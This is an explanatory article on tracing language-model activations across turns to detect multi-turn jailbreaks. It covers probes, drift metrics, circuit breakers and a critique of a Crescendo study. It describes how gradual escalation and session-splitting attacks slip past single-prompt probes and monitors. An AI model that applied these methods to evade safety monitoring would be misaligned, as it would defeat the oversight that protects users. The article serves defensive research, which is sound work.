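# Measuring how a language model's internal states change during multi-turn attacks

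## What changes inside a language model as a conversation goes on?

A multi-turn jailbreak uses several messages to get a language model to produce something it would refuse to produce if asked directly. Each message may look harmless by itself, so a filter that inspects one message at a time may miss the attack. Some researchers therefore record the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes a conversation, and compare them from one turn to the next (a turn is one user message together with the model's reply). How a language model treats text it has already processed determines what these recordings can show.

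### Tokens, layers, the cache and probes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The running example in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (Pakniyat, 2026) is GPT-2 small, an old and small model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. It represents each token of the text as a vector of 768 numbers and passes these vectors through 12 layers. An activation is the vector for one token at one layer.

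Each layer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector, so each token's vector accumulates contributions as it moves up through the model. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They describe it as a communication channel that does no processing itself and carries whatever one layer passes to a later one.

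A layer has two parts. The multi-layer perceptron, a small neural network, transforms each token's vector separately, while attention moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. A head computes a query, a key and a value for each token from the residual stream. It then compares each token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, converts the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and adds the weighted sum of the values to that token's residual stream.

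Suppose a user asks about baking bread and then writes "How long does it take?" Attention can add information about bread to the vector for "it". If the earlier message had been about a train journey, the same word would have ended up with a different vector. No other part of the model can move information between tokens, so an early message can influence a later reply only through attention.

The model writes its reply one token at a time, and computing each new token requires the keys and values of all the tokens before it. Software stores these in memory, in the key-value cache, to avoid computing them again. Zhang (2026), in *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?*, divides the work into two phases. Prefill fills the cache in a single forward pass over all the known tokens, and decoding then generates new tokens one by one, adding an entry to the cache for each. The live cache is the one that builds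 up as a conversation takes place.

People can't directly interpret thousands of numbers per token, so researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from activations. The simplest probe multiplies the activation h by a learned weight vector w, adds a constant b, and squashes the result to a number between 0 and 1: score = σ(w·h + b). In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind ran labeled texts through the model, collected one vector per token at a layer near the middle, and trained probes to separate requests for help with cyberattacks from other requests. A score above a chosen threshold triggers a countermeasure. Google has put probes informed by this work into Gemini, its main model, but the team lists multi-turn conversations among the problems it has not fully solved.

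A harm probe can give a harmless prompt a high score, because it picks up whatever separated the two classes in its training data, and that may be partly vocabulary. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of the harmful-sounding but benign prompts in an independent set.

### Multi-turn jailbreaks and Crescendo

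The formal definition in Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of these attacks, makes the role of history explicit. An attacker has a harmful objective T and at most N turns. Write H(t−1) for the history before turn t, meaning any system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation) and all earlier messages and replies. For an attacker who follows one strategy in one conversation, turn t then runs as follows:

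- The attacker chooses a message q(t) in the light of T and H(t−1).
- The model draws a reply r(t) from a probability distribution that depends on q(t) and H(t−1).
- The pair (q(t), r(t)) joins the history, which becomes H(t).

The attack succeeds if a judge's score for the model's output against T reaches a set threshold at some turn within the budget. Both the attacker's step and the model's step include the history, which separates a multi-turn jailbreak from a user trying ten phrasings of one request in ten fresh chats, each starting with an empty history. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark for such attacks, uses the same history term and adds that early turns often establish context or a benign framing, so the harmful aim may become clear only after several turns.

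In Li and colleagues' controlled experiments, attack success depended more on how deliberately the attacker organised the intent across turns than on matched increases in context length or number of queries. Length alone therefore does not seem to explain why multi-turn attacks work.

Most of the research on internal states uses the Crescendo attack. *Crescendo* (Russinovich and Salem, 2025) describes the method as gradual escalation, in which the conversation opens with an innocuous question on a related subject and each further message asks for a small step beyond the model's last reply. The model therefore writes much of the context that makes the final request succeed. In a mild test case, where the goal was a paragraph containing a swear word, the last request succeeded 99.9% of the time after two preparatory requests, but 17.3% of the time when Russinovich and Salem left out the first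 of them. In another experiment, they removed the sentence that had most pushed the model towards compliance from a reply in a successful attack, and the success rate stayed high. They conclude that the effect is cumulative. These experiments measured only behaviour, so they don't show what the accumulated context does to the model's internal states.

### Why later turns never revise earlier states

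A standard language model adds new vectors for each message instead of updating one overall impression of the conversation. The vectors for earlier turns stay exactly as they were. A person who realises at the ninth message where a chat has been heading, by contrast, will reinterpret the first eight.

The reason lies in the attention weights. Let s(i, j) be the score that a head gets from comparing the query of token i with the key of token j. The weight that token i gives to token j is

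a(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / [exp(s(i, 1)) + … + exp(s(i, i))] if j ≤ i, and a(i, j) = 0 if j > i.

The zero comes from the causal mask, which sets the score for every later token to minus infinity before the exponential. Without the mask, the model could copy the next token during training instead of learning to predict it.

Before the first layer, the vector for token i depends only on which token it is and its position in the text. In the first layer, attention adds information only from tokens 1 to i, and the remaining operations work on each vector separately, so the resulting vector depends only on tokens 1 to i. The second layer computes token i's new vector from the first-layer vectors of tokens 1 to i, none of which contains information from a token later than i. The same therefore holds after the second layer and, by the same reasoning, after every later layer. Pakniyat proves this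 formally by induction and calls the result causal prefix invariance, meaning that appending a token to a text leaves the vectors of all earlier tokens unchanged at every layer. *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025) makes the same point using the table of attention weights, to which a new token adds one row while all the existing entries stay the same.

If the first turn of a conversation takes up tokens 1 to 40, the vector for token 40 at any given layer is identical after the first, second and ninth turns. If the ninth turn reveals a harmful purpose, only the vectors for that turn's tokens and later tokens can reflect it.

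The cache's keys and values come from the residual stream, so they too never change once the model has computed them, and the cache grows only by appending new entries. Pakniyat also proves that the probabilities for the next token depend only on the cache and the newest token, so the earlier conversation can affect the next reply only through these fixed entries.

Earlier tokens keep the same vectors only under two conditions. First, the model must use standard causal attention, as most chat models do. *Causal Attention with Lookahead Keys* (2025) proposes a design that updates the keys of earlier tokens with information from later ones, so the internal states of earlier tokens would change. Second, the earlier text must remain unaltered at the start of the longer text. *KV-LTM* (2026), a proposal to give assistants a long-term memory made of stored caches, relies on exact reuse only in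 this case. If software reorders cached passages or moves them to new positions, they are not guaranteed to match a fresh computation. The same problem arises when a conversation outgrows the model's context window, which is 1,024 tokens for GPT-2 small. The oldest tokens then drop out, and if the software processes the shortened text afresh, the remaining tokens get new vectors because they can no longer draw on the dropped ones.

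### Two meanings of "evolution"

If no state ever changes, then describing a state as "evolving" over a conversation must mean comparing different states. Researchers compare them in two ways, to answer different questions.

*NeuroFilter* (2026), a system for protecting private data that AI agents handle, takes the activation at a fixed place in the prompt after the whole history up to turn t and compares it with the activation from the turn before. It calls the change "activation velocity". The two activations belong to different tokens at the ends of different messages, so the change reflects both what the conversation has built up and how the latest message differs from the last in wording and perhaps in subject, even when the change of subject is harmless.

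Researchers can also hold the text fixed and vary what comes before it. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft did this in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), using five successful Crescendo conversations, each made up of n turns of prompt and reply and ending in the jailbroken reply. They fed the model only the last k turns, varying k from 1 (the final prompt and reply alone) to n (the whole conversation), and each time read the activations at the tokens of the final reply. Because those tokens are always the same, any difference between the activations must come from the preceding turns or from the reply's later position in the text.

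A researcher could also append the same test sentence after every turn of a conversation and read the model's internal states there. Because attention is causal, the test sentence cannot alter any earlier state, so the researcher can delete its entries from the cache and continue the conversation unaffected. The drawback of using fixed text is that the readings no longer come from the point where the model wrote its reply.

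### Three kinds of measurement

The most common measurement in the literature is the isolated-prompt reading, in which the model processes one prompt, or one prompt and its reply, with no earlier conversation. A full-transcript pass runs a finished conversation through the model all at once, after which the states at every turn are available. A turn-by-turn trace is a sequence of states with at least one for each turn. The most direct way to obtain one is to record the states during the live conversation, as the model builds its cache.

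In exact arithmetic, recording a model's internal states during a live conversation gives the same result as running the full transcript through the model afterward. Each state depends only on the text up to that point, a property called causal prefix invariance. The vector at the end of turn 3 is therefore the same whether the conversation stopped there or went on for ten more turns. Hardware rounds numbers, so a rerun can differ slightly from the live cache. In one comparison of a stored cache with a fresh computation, Zhang found that the model's output scores differed by at most 0.02 and that the top choice for the next token was the same.

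The later turns of a finished transcript therefore do not affect the model's states at earlier turns. A probe that reads turn 3 from a full-transcript pass has only the information that a live monitor would have had at turn 3. Some scores calculated from these states do change, however, as the conversation gets longer. The simplest probe that Kramár and colleagues test averages its result over all tokens, so its score changes with every new message even though the results for earlier tokens stay the same. Another of their designs uses the highest-scoring tokens, so its score can only stay level or rise. A plot of either score against the turn number may show a trend that comes partly from taking an average or a maximum.

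The large gap is between these two measurements and the isolated-prompt reading. Zhang explains why in a discussion of document caches: if a model processes two passages independently, it computes the cache entries for the second without attending to the first. Likewise, if a model processes a message taken out of a chat, the resulting states are those of a conversation that began with that message. All three measurements agree only at the opening turn, provided that the system prompt and formatting are the same. How far apart they are at turn 5 has to be measured by experiment.

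| Measurement | What the model has processed at the point of reading | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated-prompt reading | One prompt, or one prompt and its reply | Does this text, without any history, produce a state like those that harmful requests produce? |
| Full-transcript pass | A finished conversation, up to the token in question | How does the state at each turn depend on everything that came before it? |
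| Turn-by-turn trace of the live conversation | The conversation so far, while it is still going on | What state was the model in when it wrote each reply, and could a monitor have acted before the next one? |

The choice matters a good deal for a gradual attack. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) point out that the last question in such an attack may have an unsafe meaning only in light of the earlier dialogue, whereas the developers of detectors that rely on internal signals had validated them on isolated prompts. They apply a detector that reads gradients (roughly, how the model's parameters would have to change to make a compliant answer more likely) to windows of one user message, then two, and so on up to the full list. Even the longest window differs from a full-transcript pass because it leaves out the model's replies, which Crescendo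 attacks build on.

The history can also consist of actions and their results instead of chat messages. For an AI agent that works at a computer's command line, *Agent MechSuits* (2026) defines the input at each step as the original task, all previous actions, and whatever the computer returned. The same causal argument applies because these are also tokens.

All three measurements miss one group of attacks. Li and colleagues describe attackers who divide a harmful objective among separate sessions and combine the answers themselves. Each session starts with an empty history and shares no keys or values with the others, so even if a defender traced every session perfectly, each trace would contain only the states for a fragment of the request. The defender would have to link the sessions to detect the attack.

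## How are internal states recorded and compared across turns?

To build a turn-by-turn trace, a researcher copies one vector out of the model at each turn and then measures how the vectors differ. Kulkarni (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Detection*, uses a typical procedure in a detector for multi-turn attacks:

1. Collect every message up to and including the latest user message, and format them with the model's chat template, a fixed layout of markers showing who wrote each message.
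2. Run the formatted text through the model.
3. Copy the output of one chosen layer at the last token. A hook, a few lines of code attached to the layer, does this without altering the computation.
4. Store the vector.
5. When the next user message arrives, repeat with the longer history.

A conversation with ten user messages gives ten vectors, each with 5,120 numbers for Qwen 2.5 32B or 8,192 for Llama 3.1 70B. Running the model once on the full transcript gives the same ten vectors, apart from rounding, if the template formats the early messages the same way in the partial and full transcripts.

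Saving internal states can introduce errors if the number format cannot hold large values. Kulkarni ran the models in BF16, a 16-bit format, and saved the vectors in a 32-bit format because some values overflowed to infinity in FP16, the other common 16-bit format. A single infinite entry would make every distance calculated from that vector unusable.

Papers also number turns differently. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, count a user message and its reply as one turn and call the empty chat before the first message turn 0. In Kulkarni's sample conversations, every message has its own turn number, so turn 9 is the user's fifth message.

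### Where the prompt ends

The chat template affects which token counts as the last one. In the format for Google's Gemma models, each message begins with an opening marker and the word "user" or "model", and ends with a closing marker. A researcher can therefore take the last token to be the end of the user's text, the closing marker, or the final token of the markers that open the model's reply.

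*The Geometry of Thought* (2026), a study of how models reason, ends each prompt with the opening of the reply. The last token is therefore always the same, and its vector can differ between two turns only because of its position and the text before it. In *Geometry of Divergence*, Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead use the vector at the final token of the user's input. If that token comes from the user's own text, part of the difference between two turns may arise because the tokens themselves differ, for example if one is a question mark and the other is a place name.

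### Which layer to read

Most of these studies record internal states from a layer in the middle of the model or somewhat later, but the exact layer varies. Liang and colleagues use layer 42 of the 64 in Qwen3-32B, while *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) uses the middle layer of the same model. Distances from the two studies are not comparable, because each layer adds to the residual stream and the vectors can have different typical lengths at different depths.

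A reading from too early a layer may miss the property of interest. Lampinen and colleagues recorded every layer and found that they could reliably decode whether an answer was factual only from layers about a third of the way through the model or later. *NeuroFilter* selects its layer by cross-validation, training a probe for each layer on part of the training data and keeping the layer whose probe does best on the rest.

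Kulkarni repeated the detection experiment at other layers and found that accuracy varied by less than 1.2 percentage points. This suggests that the choice of layer matters little for detection when the classifier is retrained at each layer, but the states may still move differently from one layer to another. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) tracked a model's states from word to word through a text and found that the direction of movement partly persisted for three further words at the last of 12 layers, but was gone after one word elsewhere in the model.

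### Which token to read

The last prompt token's vector is useful because it exists before the model starts its reply. NeuroFilter scores this vector and, if the score is too high, returns a refusal without letting the model generate a reply. The vector can't show what happens during the reply, and it omits information that the model has stored at other tokens and will look up only later.

Lu and colleagues average the vectors of all the tokens in the reply. An average depends less on any one word, and it describes the text the model actually produced. But it is available only once the reply is complete, and it dilutes brief changes. If the harmful passage takes up 20 of a reply's 400 tokens, a shift in the vectors for those tokens moves the average by only a twentieth as much. The average also discards order, so a reply that begins with a refusal and ends in compliance may look the same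 as one that does the reverse.

Researchers can also add a fixed answer to the conversation and read the vector there. Lampinen and colleagues add a test question and the word "Yes" or "No" after the real messages, then read the vector at that word. The token is always the same, but the model did not choose it.

### Trajectories across turns, tokens and layers

Many papers call a sequence of states a "trajectory", but the sequence doesn't always run across turns. A turn-by-turn trace keeps the layer fixed and records the state at one token, or one average state, from each turn.

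The Geometry of Thought measures a trajectory through the tokens of a single reply. The model first writes up to 512 tokens. A second pass over the prompt and reply together then collects the final-layer vector at the last prompt token and at each reply token. The resulting trajectory has up to 513 points, all from a one-turn conversation, and shows how the state changes as the model works through its answer.

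Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) follow a single prompt through a model's layers in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*. At each layer, they record how highly harmless prompts from a reference collection rank among the prompt's nearest neighbours. In their account, a jailbreak prompt starts out near openly malicious requests and moves towards harmless ones in later layers. This movement happens within one forward pass, so it can't show whether a later message in a chat changed the model's internal states.

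Because of this distinction, a finding from one kind of study may not apply to another. A long path through the layers doesn't imply a long path through the conversation, and a model's state may change a lot within each reply yet be nearly the same at the end of every prompt.

### Following the newest state

Kulkarni, NeuroFilter, and Liang and colleagues record the model's internal state at the newest user message, while Lu and colleagues record it over the newest reply. Both approaches track the model at the moments that matter for its behaviour, but the wording of the newest message or reply changes along with the conversation history, so either could cause a change in the recorded state.

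Lu and colleagues provide evidence of how much the latest message matters. They define a direction, the Assistant Axis, as a model's average activation when it answers as its usual helpful self minus its average activation when it plays other characters, such as a ghost or a pirate. They then had other models play the user, without attempting a jailbreak, in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four subjects. The model's replies stayed near the assistant end of the axis in conversations about coding and writing, but moved steadily away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

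To find out what caused the movement, they predicted each reply's position on the axis from an embedding of the user message before it, a vector that a separate model computes to represent the meaning of a text. The embedding of the latest message alone explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position. It explained only 10% of the variation in the change from the previous reply, which makes sense because the change also depends on the previous reply's position, which the regression did not include.

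The state in these conversations therefore seems to depend more on what the user has just written than on where the model was a turn earlier. A steady movement along the axis may come from a series of messages that would each have had much the same effect on their own. The regression can't settle this, because the simulated users wrote each message in response to the conversation so far, so the message already reflects some of the history. The regression also covers only one direction. But it is a good reason not to assume that every change in the newest state has built up over earlier turns.

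### Repeating the same test question

Lampinen and colleagues avoid the problem of changing wording by asking the same question after every turn. They start with an empty chat, add a question such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" as a user message, and add "Yes" as the model's reply. They record the vector at "Yes" in every layer, then do the same with "No" in its place. They repeat this procedure after each turn of the conversation. The test questions and answers don't remain in the conversation.

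Recording the model's internal states for both answers shows how it represents each one, including the one it would never have given. Lampinen and colleagues combine the pair into a factuality margin, which is positive when a probe scores the true answers as more factual than the false ones.

The questions come in two sets. One set is about the subject of the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia (subjective conscious experiences)?" in a chat about machine consciousness. The other set is a control, made up of generic questions that the conversation should not affect. If the vectors for a generic question, such as one about sound, shift as much as those for the question about qualia, the cause is probably something general, such as the longer text, rather than what the user and the model have said about consciousness.

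With fixed wording, the researcher learns only about the questions on the list. Lampinen and colleagues also can't rule out that asking a question shifts the state, for instance by changing the role the model is playing. This could be a serious problem in a gradual attack that depends on a fictional frame, because a blunt factual question might break that frame.

Both designs can be used on the same conversation and their results compared. If the newest state moves a long way over six turns while the states at the test answers hardly change, the messages have probably changed more than the way the model treats a given piece of text. If the states at the test answers also move, but those at the generic questions don't, the history has changed how the model represents the same words. For a jailbreak, a suitable test might be a fixed request that the model refuses in an empty chat.

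### Turning a trace into numbers

The vector recorded at turn t is h(t), and the last turn is T. The dot product x·y multiplies the vectors x and y entry by entry and adds up the results. The length of x, written ‖x‖, is the square root of x·x.

- **Projection** is p(t) = h(t)·u, where u is a direction of length 1. It measures how far the state lies along that direction, and can be negative.
- **Cosine similarity** is h(t)·h(t−1) / (‖h(t)‖ ‖h(t−1)‖). It equals 1 when two states point the same way from the origin and 0 when they are at right angles.
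- **Drift** is d(t) = ‖h(t) − h(t−1)‖, the distance between successive states.
- **Drift acceleration** is d(t) − d(t−1). It is positive when the latest step is longer than the one before.
- **Path length** is d(2) + d(3) + … + d(T), the total distance travelled.
- **Net displacement** is ‖h(T) − h(1)‖, the straight-line distance from the first state to the last.
- **Directness** is net displacement divided by path length. It is 1 for a straight path that never doubles back, and 0 for a path that ends where it began.

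To check these comparisons by hand, suppose a model's internal state is just two numbers, and a four-turn conversation produces the states (1,0), (4,4), (4,0) and (7,4).

| Turn | State | Step from previous state | Drift | Drift acceleration | Cosine similarity to previous state | Path length so far | Projection on first axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1,0) | – | – | – | – | 0 | 1 |
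| 2 | (4,4) | (3,4) | 5 | – | 0.71 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | (4,0) | (0,−4) | 4 | −1 | 0.71 | 9 | 4 |
| 4 | (7,4) | (3,4) | 5 | 1 | 0.87 | 14 | 7 |

The path length is 14. The last state differs from the first by (6, 4), so the net displacement is √52, or about 7.2. The directness is the net displacement divided by the path length, or about 0.515, which means the state ended about half as far from its starting point as the total distance it moved.

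Suppose the first axis is a direction associated with harmful requests. Between turns 2 and 3 the state moves by 4, nearly as far as in the other steps, but its projection onto the first axis stays at 4. All the movement is along the second axis, which might represent a change of subject or tone. A detector that measures only drift would register a large change that a detector measuring only the projection would not.

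Reversing the conversation gives the states (7,4), (4,0), (4,4) and (1,0). The drifts, path length, net displacement and directness stay the same, but the projections are now 7, 4, 4 and 1. The projections show that one conversation moves towards the harmful end and the other moves away from it. The distances can't show this because they measure only how far the state moved.

Cosine similarity misses a different kind of change because it ignores the length of the vectors. If a state moves from (4,0) to (8,0), the drift is 4 and the projection doubles, but the cosine similarity between the two states is 1.

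### Choosing a direction

How informative a projection is depends on the direction chosen. Internal states have thousands of dimensions, and most of their variation lies outside any one direction. When Lu and colleagues analysed ordinary assistant replies, the main dimensions of their persona space together accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in the activations. They think the rest probably reflects the content and grammar of the replies.

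NeuroFilter trained one probe to recognise attempts to extract private information from an agent that handles insurance claims, and another for an agent that schedules interviews. The two probes' directions were almost at right angles in every layer, so an attack that moved the state far along the insurance direction could leave the scheduling score unchanged. In the invented example, the step from turn 2 to turn 3 leaves the first axis unchanged in the same way.

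Measuring distance doesn't require choosing a direction. Kulkarni reports that the direction of movement varied between attacks, but that the path length, which measures how far a conversation has moved regardless of direction, was consistently greater than in harmless conversations. The attacks belonged to six categories, so the absence of a shared direction fits with NeuroFilter's finding that even two privacy settings need separate directions. Kulkarni's main classifier receives the full activation at each turn as well as five numbers: the drift, the cosine similarity, the path length, the drift acceleration and the average drift so far.

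### Activation velocity and the two kinds of "cumulative drift"

NeuroFilter defines the activation velocity at turn t as

v(t) = [h(t) − h(t−1)] / Δt,

with the time step Δt set to 1. Unlike the drift, it has a direction as well as a size. In the invented example the velocities are the steps (3,4), (0,−4) and (3,4).

NeuroFilter then trains a linear probe on these velocities, which gives a weight vector w, and adds up the dot products:

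C(t) = v(1)·w + v(2)·w + … + v(t)·w.

NeuroFilter calls this sum, C(t), the cumulative activation drift. Kulkarni uses nearly the same name, "cumulative drift", for the path length, which is a different quantity. In NeuroFilter's sum, the intermediate states cancel because each one is added in one velocity and subtracted in the next. This leaves [h(t) − h(0)]·w, where h(0) is the starting state. C(t) is therefore the net movement along the direction of w, scaled by the length of w, regardless of the route.

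Starting from the first state with w = (1,0), the velocities in the example contribute 3, 0 and 3, for a total of 6. With w = (0,1), they contribute 4, −4 and 4, for a total of 4. The path length is 14 in either case. Kulkarni's quantity cannot fall during a conversation, but NeuroFilter's falls whenever the state moves back. Under NeuroFilter, a user who strays near a sensitive subject and then leaves it can therefore return to a low score.

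NeuroFilter trains its probe on single steps rather than on the displacement from the start, even though only the endpoints count. This choice affects only which w the training finds. The two versions performed similarly in a preliminary comparison. The displacement probe missed two Crescendo attacks, a style absent from its training data, and the velocity probe, which was trained on single steps, raised one false alarm.

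### Measuring turns and spread

Liang and colleagues add two measures of a trajectory's shape. They want to distinguish agents' successful attempts from failing ones on mathematics, coding and customer-service tasks that take many turns, but the formulas apply to any trace.

Their temporal curvature is the cosine of the angle between two successive steps, v(t)·v(t−1) / (‖v(t)‖ ‖v(t−1)‖). A value near 1 means the state keeps moving in the same direction, 0 means it turns at a right angle, and −1 means it reverses. Kulkarni's cosine similarity compares the states themselves instead of the steps between them. In the invented example, the cosine similarities are all above 0.7, but the curvature is −0.8 at both turns where it is defined. The states stay in the same general region while each step partly undoes the one before.

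Liang and colleagues found negative median curvature for most combinations of task and model, and interpret it as a tendency for each update to reverse the last. Curvature can also be negative without this tendency. If every message put the model into an unrelated state scattered around a common average, successive steps would have a cosine of about −0.5, because a state far from the average is usually followed by one closer to it. The difference between failed and successful attempts is more informative than the sign. Average curvature was lower in failed attempts for all six combinations, by 0.03 to 0.15.

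The other measure, the variance slope, measures how the spread of the states changes over the conversation. After each turn, Liang and colleagues add up the squared distances of all the states so far from their average and divide by the number of states minus one. They then fit a straight line to these values. In the example the values are 12.5, 8.3 and 11.3, so the line slopes slightly down even though the final state is the farthest from the first. Longer conversations tend to look more curved and more spread out whatever their content, so Liang and colleagues compare attempts at the same turn number.

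## Do harm probes trained on single prompts recognise a gradual attack?

Most harm probes are trained on single prompts, with or without the replies. If these probes also worked on conversations that turn harmful step by step, defenders could use them there unchanged. The most direct test is the Crescendo experiment by Bullwinkel and colleagues, who held the final reply fixed and varied how many turns came before it. They ran it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has ordinary safety training, and on a copy of that model hardened with a technique called circuit breakers.

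### How circuit breakers work

Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but the model can still write the harmful answer if an attacker gets past the refusal. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tried to disrupt the model's internal states as it writes such an answer. They fine-tuned the model on a circuit breaker set of harmful replies and a retain set of text that it should handle as before: instructional conversations, harmless questions that sound dangerous and, for Llama-3, refusals.

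For each example, let h be the activation in the original model and h′ the activation in the copy under training. On harmful examples the training penalty is max(0, cos(h, h′)), which drops to zero once the new activation is at right angles to the old one. On retain examples the penalty is the distance ‖h − h′‖, which keeps the activation close to where it was. Training begins with all the weight on the first penalty and ends with equal weight on both. The finished model tends to produce incoherent text when it starts to write something harmful. When Bullwinkel and colleagues gave it five harmful requests directly, it refused four and answered the fifth with a string of disconnected words.

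Zou and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B with nine attack methods and with the plain request. On average across these ten conditions, 38.1% of attempts succeeded against the original model and 3.8% against the hardened one. The model's score on a test of general conversation fell only from 8.05 to 8.00 after hardening.

Crescendo did far better, succeeding 64.2% of the time against the original model and 54.2% against the hardened one. Bullwinkel and colleagues had an attacker model run 20 Crescendo attacks for each of ten harmful objectives, with up to ten turns and ten retries per attack, and had another model judge the results.

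Comparing 54.2% with 3.8% exaggerates the difference, because the two studies used different requests and different judges. Comparing the two models within each study is fairer, and still shows a wide gap. Circuit breakers eliminated about 90% of the successful attacks in the tests by Zou and colleagues, but only about 16% of the successful Crescendo attacks. The Crescendo rates are also rough. Against the hardened model, they ranged from 7% to 94% depending on the objective. Most are not multiples of 5%, as they would be if 20 attacks had been scored for each objective, so some attacks seem to be missing from the count.

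### The same reply after more and more history

The automated judge's labels for which attacks succeeded did not always match the researchers' own, so the researchers carried out five attacks by hand against the hardened model and studied those. The objectives concerned a petrol bomb, an illegal drug, a firearm, self-harm and a phishing email.

The probes were small neural networks trained on 2,400 prompt-reply pairs from the retain set and 2,400 from the circuit breaker set. Each token of a reply was a separate training example, represented by a vector of 4,096 numbers, and the probes learned to predict which set it came from. The probe for the original model read the last layer, because harmful and harmless examples are generally easier to separate in later layers. The hardened model's probe read layer 20 of 32, where the circuit breakers act. On test data, the probes were right 99.7% of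 the time for the original model and 99.9% for the hardened one.

The researchers then gave each model the last k turns of each attack and counted how many tokens of the final reply the probe classified as harmful. In both models, the share of tokens classified as harmful tended to fall as k increased. Bullwinkel and colleagues plot these shares but don't list the values. The sharpest drop usually came when k rose from one to two. The firearm conversation was the exception, with no sharp drop at that step, and the researchers suggest that the circuit breaker set may contain too few examples like it. When the models had the whole conversation, the reply's activations lay closer to the benign examples than to the harmful ones.

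They also kept the final reply and replaced the conversation before it in three ways. Replacing it with the harmful request itself consistently raised the share of harmful tokens by a large amount.

Merging the whole history into one long user message barely changed the shares, so it made little difference whether the model's earlier replies were marked as the assistant's or placed inside a user message. When the hardened model wrote new replies to the merged prompts, it complied in four of the five conversations and refused in the firearm case. Merging therefore changed the model's behaviour in one conversation but hardly affected the probe's reading of the old reply, which suggests that something the probe doesn't measure also influences whether the model refuses.

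Masking the model's earlier replies, to stop the final reply from drawing on them, raised the share of harmful tokens in some conversations, including the one about drugs, and changed it much less in others. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that the user's messages matter most in the conversations that changed less. Whether the results support this depends on how the mask worked. If it blocked only the direct route from the earlier replies to the final one, information from those replies could still have arrived through the model's representations of the user messages in between, which had already drawn on them.

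### Does Crescendo work by keeping the model's states benign?

Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that Crescendo works because no single message contains anything explicitly harmful, so the model's states stay in a benign region at every turn. On this account, by the last turn the model has all the context it needs to write the harmful answer but still represents that answer as benign.

This claim is about what happens over the course of a conversation, but the experiment examined only the last reply. Removing early turns shows how the model would have represented that reply if the conversation had begun later. For a four-turn attack, these readings and readings taken at each successive reply have only one state in common, the last reply with all earlier turns included.

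| Reading | With early turns removed | In chronological order |
|---|---|---|
| First | Reply 4 after message 4 alone | Reply 1 after message 1 |
| Second | Reply 4 after turn 3 and message 4 | Reply 2 after turn 1 and message 2 |
| Third | Reply 4 after turns 2–3 and message 4 | Reply 3 after turns 1–2 and message 3 |
| Fourth | Reply 4 after turns 1–3 and message 4 | Reply 4 after turns 1–3 and message 4 |

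To check whether the states stayed benign throughout, the researchers would have had to apply their probe to the first three replies as well.

The sharpest drop comes between k = 1 and k = 2, when the next-to-last turn is restored, so it reflects the most recent exchange rather than a long build-up. One of the attacks ends with the question "how did they make them?", and it is unclear what "them" refers to without the turn before it. Part of the drop may simply come from giving the reply a context in which it makes sense.

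The way the researchers chose the attacks makes the probe likely to classify the hardened model's states as benign. Zou and colleagues had trained this model to break down when its states resemble those of the circuit breaker set, and the probe detects resemblance to the same set. Bullwinkel and colleagues then selected attacks in which the model wrote a fluent harmful reply. A reply that produced strongly "harmful" states would probably have turned into nonsense and been left out of the study. The same trend in the original model is better evidence, because that model has no circuit breakers. But the hardened model wrote the replies, so the conversations are off-policy for the original model.

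The test accuracies are less impressive than they look because they don't show how well the probes classify entirely new replies. Section 3.2 of the paper and its appendix on the probes both describe a dataset in which each example is one token, split at random into 80% training and 20% test data. Tokens from the same reply would then end up in both sets. For a reply of 100 tokens, the chance that all of them land in the test set is 0.2^100, which is practically zero, so the probes would have trained on parts of nearly every reply they were tested on. Neighbouring tokens in a reply share a subject and a style, which a probe can learn to recognise. Splitting the dataset by reply would have avoided this overlap. The five Crescendo conversations were not in the training data, so the split doesn't directly invalidate the probes' readings on them, but it leaves open how far to trust the probes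 on any new text.

Five conversations are also a small sample, even if they contain many tokens. If the share were equally likely to rise or fall at the first step, it would fall in at least four of five conversations about 19% of the time, though most of the falls here were sharp. All five attacks succeeded, and there were no harmless conversations of similar length for comparison, so the study can't show that a falling share distinguishes attacks from ordinary chats, or successful attacks from failed ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues say it is hard to know how far the probes capture harmfulness and how far they capture some other difference between the training examples and the Crescendo conversations.

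A harm probe trained on single prompts scores the same words differently depending on the conversation before them, and in successful Crescendo attacks it can classify them as benign.

### Evidence that the harm stays readable

In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (USENIX Security 2026), Liu, He and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that signs of harm are present inside the model even when it complies. They trained a probe for every layer at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything, and tested seven models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Wrapping harmful prompts in harmless-sounding framing, such as a statement that the content is fictional, reduced the models' refusals by 41%, while the performance of probes in the middle layers fell by only 6%.

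Such a prompt adds a disclaimer but still contains the harmful words, whereas the last message of a Crescendo attack may contain none. The result supports the idea that a model can represent harmful content and still comply, but it doesn't show that a probe would detect harm that is apparent only when the messages are read together.

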